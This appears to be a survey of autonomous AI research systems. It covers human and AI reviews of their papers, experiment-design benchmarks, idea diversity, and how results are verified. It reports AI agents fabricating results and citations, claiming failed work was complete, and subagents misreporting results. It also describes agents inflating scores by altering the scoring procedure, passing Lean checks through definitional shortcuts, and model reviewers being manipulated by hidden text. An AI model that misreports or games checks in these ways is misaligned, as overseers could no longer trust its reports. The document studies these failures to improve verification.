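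Of 48 planned papers, three were never produced and eight were under three pages long. Three AI reviewers assessed the remaining 37 and accepted 10. Five of those came from a system called Agent Laboratory, and none came from the 2025 version of The AI Scientist. Three people then reviewed each accepted paper. They mostly recommended rejection or borderline rejection, and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations.

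Across the ten papers, the overall ratings from people and from AI reviewers correlated only weakly, at 0.29. Their ratings of soundness (0.77) and of the importance of the contribution (0.84) correlated much more strongly. Ten papers are too few for precise estimates, and the AI reviewers had already accepted all of them, which tends to weaken a correlation.

CycleResearcher, one of the six systems Gaddipati and colleagues evaluated, writes papers without running experiments, so any experimental result in them is invented. Yet reviewers reported fabrication in 33 percent of evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate of the six. The reviewers judged the manuscripts, and the benchmark did not check the underlying experiments. Apparently, even experienced readers who know that a machine wrote a paper can fail to notice that its experiments were never run if the writing is fluent.

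Most of the systems in *MLReplicate*, which appeared in 2026, ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025. The results are a fair account of those systems as released, but they are weak evidence of how the same pipelines would perform with a current model.

The age of the models is also a problem for a comparison from August 2026. For *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) gave 15 research proposals written by FARS to four other systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. Three AI reviewers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the 60 resulting papers and FARS's own 15 on a scale of 1 to 5. FARS's papers averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on the reviewer. Gemini and Claude gave nearly all the other papers a 1.

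The contest favoured FARS in several ways. Its rivals all ran on GPT-4o and worked from proposals that FARS had written for itself. Ravideshik and Kejriwal chose only proposals for which FARS had released data. Because The AI Scientist produces a separate paper for each idea, Ravideshik and Kejriwal had a language model merge three of its papers into one, which probably did not help its results.

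FARS scored highest, but its papers averaged under 2.5 out of 5. Gemini's and Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.907, which mainly shows that both models could distinguish FARS papers from the rest, since they gave nearly all of the 60 other papers the lowest score and most of the 15 FARS papers something higher. The correlation is much weaker evidence that they could rank the good papers, though Ravideshik and Kejriwal take it as evidence that automated review is reliable. GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with those of the other two models, at about 0.32, and no person reviewed any of the papers.

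### One model, two opposite verdicts

Nam and colleagues report the most favourable human review of any of these systems. Nine experienced reviewers read 33 papers by ScientistTwo, all on problems taken from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. They rated each paper from 1 to 5, first on its own and then against accepted human-written papers, with 3 in the comparison meaning the two were equal.

| Aspect | Rating on its own | Compared with human papers |
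|---|---|---|
| Introduction and related work | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Soundness of the method | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Baselines and benchmarks | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ablations | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Insight and limitations | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Overall readiness for a leading conference | 3.7 | 3.0 |

ScientistTwo did better on experiments, slightly worse on method, and equally well overall. Its results were much better than those of FARS, even allowing for the different scales.

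Several features of the study make the comparison easier for the system. The 33 papers are the system's successes from 38 attempted problems. People had also supplied a good question and a strong baseline for each project by writing the original papers. The main text doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which papers a machine had written.

The results also depend on where the problems came from. On problems from NeurIPS, the Stanford reviewer, which was not used to develop the system, accepted 75.8 percent of ScientistTwo's papers and 76.3 percent of the human ones. On problems from ICML 2026 "spotlights", a label for the stronger accepted papers, it accepted 69.4 percent of ScientistTwo's papers and 96.9 percent of the human ones. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet reach spotlight quality.

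ScientistTwo used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.8 doing the coding and experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a different kind of task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and got a very different result.

In a method called shadow evaluation, an agent received the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, without their methods or findings. The answers were not online, so the agent could not look them up. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model built for tabular data no longer resembles the data it learned from.

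For each question, the agent had six days, \$3,000 of model use, GPUs, its own computer, the open web and several AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no scientific help.

The graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agent had handled all the engineering, from debugging rented GPUs to running hundreds of experiments, and its literature review impressed both graders. Its first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas, and it made a few minor findings that interested them. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have that effect.

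The problems began when early experiments failed. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. In the other project, it tried and discarded six approaches within 14 hours, using tests too small to settle much. It then argued that no approach of this kind would work. David Africa, one of the graders, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

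AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims but never started over. When it finished both projects, it had spent less than half of its budget for model use.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They published the reviews and logs so that others could check their judgments. To test whether the harness had caused the problems, they repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a real-world dataset, whereas the first had relied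 almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But it too ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Gusev and Bernal Neira attribute part of the contrast with ScientistTwo to the system built around the model, but the tasks also differed. ScientistTwo always had a published result to beat, while the agent in the shadow evaluation had to work out for itself what would count as a good answer. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though no one has run the two systems on the same problem.

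### The faults that recur

The most common complaint is that the experiments are too narrow. Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 categorize the comments in the FARS reviews. Criticism of experiments appeared in 92.9 percent of reviews, including all 50 that gave the top score of 6. Nearly half of the reviews complained of too few datasets or domains, and missing ablations and weak baselines each came up in about a third. Part of this is because FARS writes short papers, but the rubric allowed for that, and reviewers still found papers whose few experiments did not support the central claim.

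More compute alone would probably not fix this, because the agent in the shadow evaluation had money to spare and still relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion.

Unsupported claims often follow from narrow experiments. Overinterpretation came up in 17.7 percent of the FARS reviews. In the shadow evaluation's data project, the agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that they did not help, and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

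Fabrication is rarer but more serious. The FARS reviewers had the code and logs, so they could look for it directly. The table shows how many of the 282 reviews described each kind of integrity problem, and how many of those also recorded a formal violation.

| Problem | Reviews describing it | Also recorded as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as leaving out unfavourable runs | 64 | 22 |
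| Contradictory numbers or statements within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Faulty language or reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

Fabrication like this looks easier to fix than poor judgment. Nam and colleagues audited 49 ScientistTwo papers, and rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in every case. In the shadow evaluation, subagents (agents that the main agent had started) made up or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

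AI systems still behave badly under deliberate pressure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (November 2026) cites SciIntegrity-Bench, a benchmark of situations designed to test research integrity. Across 231 runs, 34.2 percent ended in failure or flawed output. The paper adds that some AI reviewers notice integrity problems and still give a score high enough for acceptance, so a warning in the text of a review may not affect the decision.

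Agents also report unfinished work as complete. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 benchmark of 97 full scientific workflows, of which the best configurations finished 20. Among the benchmark's runs of ten models in Claude Code, a widely used harness, three quarters of those that failed ended with a message saying that the work was complete. This is especially damaging in an unattended pipeline, where the next stage may accept the message without checking it. The problem was milder in the shadow evaluation, where the agent declared its papers finished but openly reported that its own reviewer had rated them below the bar.

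Some results are correct but not new. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which an AI system went through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. Experts graded 200 of them and found 63 correct. Only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries.

Human reviews of complete AI-written papers are scarcer outside machine learning and mathematics. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system for bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data. One human reviewer gave five of its manuscripts an average of 7.0 out of 10, close to the 7.39 from AI reviewers. The reviewer thought the methods were better than the presentation, and found missing figures and empty or fabricated citation markers in the two weakest papers. In FARS, the presentation was better than the substance, but one reviewer and five papers can't establish a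 difference between fields.

### What newer models have overtaken

Many of these limits may already be out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira separated the tests of research agents that researchers ran once from those they repeated on later models. Only the repeated tests can show progress, and all of them show a great deal.

| Test | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks: reproducing published results from their code and data | 21% (2024) | 78% (model from late 2025) |
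| MLE-bench: machine learning competitions | 17% (October 2024) | 64% (February 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench Science: 70 tasks from real research workflows | 22% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 65% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Terminal-Bench Science is the most useful of the three here because it tests the models behind several of the verdicts above. Its tasks include analysing data, running simulations and fitting models. Claude Opus 4.8, which ran both ScientistTwo's experiments and the main shadow evaluation, scored 10 percent. The two rejected papers came from this model. Within months, other models could do more than half of the tasks, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 53 percent.

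Some well-known negative results come from tests run only once. In early 2025, the best agent scored 27 percent on a subset of a test of replicating machine learning papers, while human experts scored 41 percent on the same subset. On PRBench, a 2026 test, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. Both results apply to the models tested at the time, so they don't show the limits of current models.

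Changes to the harness have helped less consistently. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study the logs and improve the harness for the main experiment. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the basic problems. Letting Opus 4.8 reason at greater length was more effective. In the pilot runs, which had reasoning turned off, it had skimmed the literature and produced papers too poor to send to the graders.

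It is less clear how far the rising scores reflect better finished papers, because none of the three tests in the table requires an agent to choose a question or decide what evidence would answer it. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, makes a related criticism of Terminal-Bench Science, that its tasks do not require agents to draw conclusions from noisy data or choose between competing explanations. *SciWorkBench* gives agents raw or imperfect data from published experiments and leaves them to decide which evidence to trust.

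In the shadow evaluation, Opus 4.8 could already do the engineering but failed at deciding which experiments were worth running and when to abandon an approach. GPT-6 Astra's 65 percent is strong evidence that newer models are much better at carrying out research tasks, but weaker evidence that they are better at choosing them.

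## How systems choose questions and experiments

Research judgment includes at least two skills: choosing a question worth answering and choosing the experiments to answer it. *TastyBench*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, calls these strategic taste and tactical taste, respectively. Tactical taste is much easier to measure. When a program can score each attempt, the best model now uses its experiments more efficiently than human experts do. The evidence on strategic taste is mostly indirect.

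### Experiments for a given question

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal (October 2026) to measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, separately from how well it codes. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data, training language models and making them resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published one task that they had left out of the benchmark.

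In that task, the contestant selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in each language. Every language counts equally, although the pool has nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The contestant has to find out how strictly to filter the pages and how often to repeat the Zulu ones, and each training run uses part of the budget.

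The contestant, which may be a model or a person, describes each experiment in words and never writes or runs the code. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The agent does not know whether a person or a model wrote the description, and it must reject any description that leaves out something important rather than fill the gap itself. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

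Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Each model's result is the average of its six attempts at a task, so the study compares a typical model run with the best attempt from about three people.

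The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed to reach it. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. If an expert reaches that score after 40 GPU hours and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model instead uses all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its multipliers, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

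Experiments run one at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the score in half the time on the same chip, not that half as many chips would be enough.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
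| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose whole interval lies above 1 in the standard set-up. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its figure is based on the other seven. Its runs cost \$282 on average, about one thirtieth of the \$9,123 average for the experts' runs, which includes the experts' pay.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14 percent above the best expert. Both trends can hold because progress within a run usually slows. If the last 20 hours bring only a small gain, a contestant that chooses slightly better experiments can save most of those hours.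 The multiplier is therefore a better measure of speed than of the quality of the final result.

Extra thinking between experiments may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle waiting for an experiment. It began writing down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no gain.

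### What quick scores leave untested

TasteVal's tasks give fast, reliable feedback. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the score contestants see closely tracks the hidden score that counts. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores, so these figures also understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

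The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This may be partly habit, which better instructions could change.

TasteVal also shows little about originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as their final answers. Some followed existing recipes, some combined published components, and some altered a component, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20 percent followed a recipe, 72 percent combined components and 8 percent altered one. With 40 GPU hours and a clear score to raise, inventing something may be a poor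 strategy for anyone.

Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts on these tasks, but it also wrote the two papers rejected in the shadow evaluation. Contestants in TasteVal know in advance what counts as a good answer, so a high multiplier is weak evidence that a model can manage an open-ended project.

### Recognizing a good proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' strategic taste by asking them to choose between two AI safety research proposals, across 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

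The human standard is shaky, since the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The benchmark therefore leaves out close calls, where judgment may matter most. Because the researchers' preferences serve as the correct answers, it also cannot show that a model has better judgment than they do.

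*TastyBench* instead tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Models from late 2025 did poorly, but the post suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of a project's quality.

### When the agent picks the question

In the five final runs that Fujimura reported in October 2026, the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, received a broad area (societal problems and open data) and a procedure for finding a question. It listed recent computing technologies and looked for other fields where they removed an obstacle. It wrote at least twelve candidate questions and discarded any whose answer followed from definitions or could not be checked against public data. It then scored the rest and obtained a critique from a second model.

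The procedure was meant to improve how the agent chose questions. In the first development run, which had neither a field nor a procedure, the agent listed two candidates, picked a variant of a classic probability puzzle and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In a later run with computer science as the field, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The agent seemed to be drawing its topics from the resource limits in its instructions.

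The five final runs produced 77 candidates across nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but the chosen studies were similar. Four of the five used annual satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what each patch of land looks like from space. One examined whether these could detect changes in tree cover, and another whether they could help map small wetlands. The similarity is partly due to the procedure, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against.

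The critic changed how the agent measured the answer in every run, but it never changed which question the agent chose. Two AI reviewers rated the questions at 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, and in 19 of their 20 reviews they called the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura reports no human reviews. His runs show that an agent can find a workable question and answer it without help, but they give little reason to think the questions were important.

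### A narrow range of ideas

Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and are prone to "myopic hill-climbing", meaning they explore few ideas and keep making small improvements close to where they started. They did not measure this directly, but some of their runs fit the description. For example, when The Agentic Scientist improved the training of a small mathematical model, the gains came from tuning settings and combining published techniques.

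Another of their runs went better. It began with a published method that splits a long document into chunks and turns each chunk into a small adjustment to a language model. Using Claude Opus 5, the system tried new architectures and training objectives, but accuracy on an artificial retrieval test never rose above 51.7 percent. It then merged the adjustments differently depending on the question being asked, which raised accuracy to 90.8 percent. Two smaller changes brought it to 98.0 percent. So an agent can sometimes drop a failing approach and find the real obstacle, at least when every attempt gets a score.

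In other studies, agents narrowed their search as a run went on. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents began with diverse ideas and ended up testing one setting after another. It also reports that Claude Code repeatedly mistook a standard way of adjusting the learning rate for a creative breakthrough. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared agents with people on past public machine learning competitions from Kaggle. The agents did most of their strategic thinking in the first quarter of a run and settled into refining one approach sooner than people did.

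Narrowing can be sensible when the first approach is good, but *Organon* (2026) gives an example of its downside. On one optimization problem, six of eight attempts at improvement went to a group of near-identical programs, while one attempt outside the group produced the largest gain of the run. The agent responded by reserving some attempts for less explored ideas, but its last 23 attempts set no new record.

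*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) is one of two larger studies of ideas before anyone tests them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then gave those works to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ones. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 23 to 39 percent of the models' ideas and 5 percent of the human ones.

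The prompt may account for some of this difference, since it told models to look for gaps across the papers they received, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first drafts.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent designs and five models, starting from sets of five related papers. They measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Within a research area, the machine ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers. This pattern held in all of the twelve fields except mathematics. The machine ideas covered 28.5 percent of the following year's most common research keywords, while human papers that cited the starting set covered 36.5 percent.

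The agents' ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers than human follow-up papers did, but the comparison exaggerates this because an agent built its idea from all five starting papers, whereas a human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited just one. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced an even narrower range of ideas, so more capable models do not necessarily produce more varied ones. A difference of 7.5 percent is modest for a single idea, but it could matter if thousands of laboratories rely on the same few models.

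### From promise to result

An idea can look good on paper and fail in practice. The best evidence on this comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), though it is now mostly of historical interest because the machine-generated ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about language models to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and the model had generated the other 24, but the researchers did not know where the ideas came from. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could adjust the experiments but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the results blind.

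| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | Machine ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The machine ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work started, but lower afterward. Their scores fell significantly more, though the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each project counted once. The study therefore does not establish that human ideas led to better research, but it does show that the machine ideas lost their early lead in practice and that scores given before the work started were mostly poor predictors of later scores.

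Newer models may well have closed this gap, but judging written ideas without carrying them out cannot show whether they have. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tests idea generation more realistically by giving a model only the name of a subfield and a tool for searching papers. But it relies on the 2025 study by Si and colleagues for its warning that machine ideas often fall short of their promise.

### Is judgment the lasting human contribution?

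Many researchers expect people to keep doing the part of science that requires judgment. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result in which people identified the problem and GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula, and contrasts the model's pattern recognition with the leap of "knowing where to look". Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI is augmenting human creativity in the mathematical sciences rather than displacing it. Dan Cohen writes in his newsletter Humane Ingenuity that advanced research values distinctive questions more than airtight answers. His example is Benoît Mandelbrot's "How Long Is the Coast of Britain?", which sounds like something to look up but led to a new field of mathematics.

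The claim that people design experiments better than AI systems is already out of date for well-defined problems with quick feedback. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a compute multiplier of 0.28, which put it far behind human experts. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 was ahead of the best expert. People still seem better at telling a real effect from noise, but that is a much narrower claim.

No one has yet measured whether people choose research questions better than AI systems do. The available tests compare models with human preferences, citations or published papers, and a question as odd as Mandelbrot's might do badly on all three. People still choose the question even when the system does much of the research. Only one paper from The Agentic Scientist has passed outside peer review, at the ALIFE 2026 conference. It was about a way of training neural networks without the usual backward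 pass of error signals. The developers chose that direction, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid method, and the system devised a way to extend the technique from two categories to many. This example doesn't show whether the system could have found an equally good direction itself.

A direct test would give agents and researchers the same broad area, let each choose their own questions, and investigate both sets. Si and colleagues needed about a hundred hours of a researcher's time to carry out each idea. Agents could now do much of that work at far lower cost, but judging which answers were worth having would be harder.

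## How results are checked

The strongest check on an AI scientist's work is a proof assistant, but it applies only to claims that someone can state and prove in a formal language. For computational results, people or agents can rerun the code and trace each reported number to its log. Everything else depends on the judgment of human or model reviewers, and both miss a lot. Humans also review results far more slowly than AI systems produce them.

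### Machine-checked proofs

A proof in Lean is code in which every step must follow from definitions, accepted axioms or theorems that Lean has already checked. A program called the kernel checks the steps, and it is kept small so that people can audit it. Users can also export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026).

If a proof checker accepts a proof that relies on no unproved assumptions, the formal statement is true unless the checker itself is faulty. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions one such fault, which Lean's developers described in August 2026. Trusting the checker is still a much smaller worry than trusting the model that wrote the proof. No researcher can personally verify every result, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*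 (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

Formally verifying a proof used to be very slow. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than a decade and ended in 2014. Now any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can formally verify their own results, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

A Lean proof can compile without being complete. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that assumes a step instead of proving it, so evaluators usually search proofs for that word. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, also examined the axioms behind every compiled proof. Among other models, they tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialized in proofs, on university competition problems. In one setting, 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled and passed the word search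 still depended on the placeholder. An earlier report had traced this loophole to a fault in one version of Lean that let a certain command leave a gap without flagging it. Lean can list a proof's axioms automatically, so evaluators who know about the loophole can easily close it.

A shortcut in a definition is harder to catch than a skipped part of a proof. Suppose an agent has to prove that every stable system eventually comes to rest, and it defines "stable" as "eventually comes to rest". The theorem is then trivially true. Every step is valid and the list of axioms shows nothing wrong, because the agent has changed what the theorem means. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of such shortcuts, without a real proof.

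An honest mistake can also change the meaning of a formal statement. The Xena post gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. Anyone trying to prove the statement would soon discover this particular mistake, because a false statement has no proof.

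A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formalization in kinetic theory, which studies large collections of moving particles. Lean accepted a statement about a class of functions, but a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function. A 2026 audit of Lean benchmarks found hundreds of defects, including statements whose conditions nothing could satisfy.

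Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. This usually takes much less reading than the proof, but not always. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement is only a few lines long, but its file draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means.

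Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional cases. He considers Axiom's proof of the statement the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

Checking a result can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

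In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible, and warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. One reason for caution is that a faulty definition affects every later theorem that uses it.

In applied fields, a custom program can sometimes check results as Lean does, but a new checker can have faults. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a pipeline that computes lower bounds for optimization problems, along with certificates, which are files of evidence that a separate program can check. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. In a later audit, an agent found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, and a new campaign with the repaired pipeline certified 203. Nobody showed any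 of the bounds to be false, but many had lacked a valid justification.

### Rerunning code and tracing numbers

Much research outside mathematics can be checked through its code. Checkers can rerun the original code on the original data to see whether they get the same numbers. They can also trace a number in the paper back to the script that produced it and then to the log of the run. If a paper reports 84.2 percent accuracy, that figure should appear in the output of a run with the settings the paper describes. Together, these methods can catch invented results, numbers copied from the wrong run and experiments that never finished.

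Human research is rarely rerun to check it, and when it is, the results often can't be reproduced. In a 2018 study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent. A rerun can take a person days or weeks, so agents could make reruns much more common. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers.

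AI scientists are well suited to checks based on execution logs because the harness can record everything as it happens. Automated verifiers with access to such logs detected nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted. They caught fewer of the inconsistencies between a paper and its code, probably because finding these requires understanding both.

Rerunning an experiment can't show that it was sound. Agents using Kimi K3 raised their score by changing the scoring procedure, and a rerun would have returned the same inflated score. If an agent tries forty settings and reports only the best, rerunning that one will confirm the number but won't reveal the other thirty-nine. A reviewer could find those by reading complete logs.

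A rerun also can't show whether a finding would hold up in a new experiment. In large replication projects, only 36 percent of results in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics did. Any repeat of a physical experiment needs a laboratory.

### Review by other models

A model can read a whole paper and comment on anything in it, including whether the experiments answer the question. It is also quick, taking 15 to 30 minutes per paper when Ravideshik and Kejriwal had three models review the output of several AI scientists.

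Having several models check a result works very well if their mistakes are independent. If each of nine reviewers independently has a 30 percent chance of missing an error, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual chance would probably be higher.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the majority's. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two models, which would be 0 if they erred independently and 1 if they always erred together. The average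 was 0.391.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges are worth 9 ÷ 1 = 9 votes with no correlation and 9 ÷ 9 = 1 vote with perfect correlation. With the measured correlation of 0.391, they are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18 votes. More judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the result approaches 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.56 votes, as k grows.

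The panel's accuracy was correspondingly poor. Its majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.79 votes, so their errors also overlapped, but much less.

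These figures may not carry over to scientific papers. The task was classifying sentences, and some judges were old models such as GPT-4o. When people disagree about a pair, a model that departs from the majority may also have a defensible reading. Still, Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on two other sets of sentences and when models chose the better of two responses. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

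Agreement between model reviewers, such as Gemini and Claude in Ravideshik and Kejriwal's study, is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models that make the same mistake would also agree. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite other studies that found that models favour their own writing and that hidden text in a submission can manipulate them. A model's review, a rerun and a formal proof are less likely to share a fault than reviews by three models.

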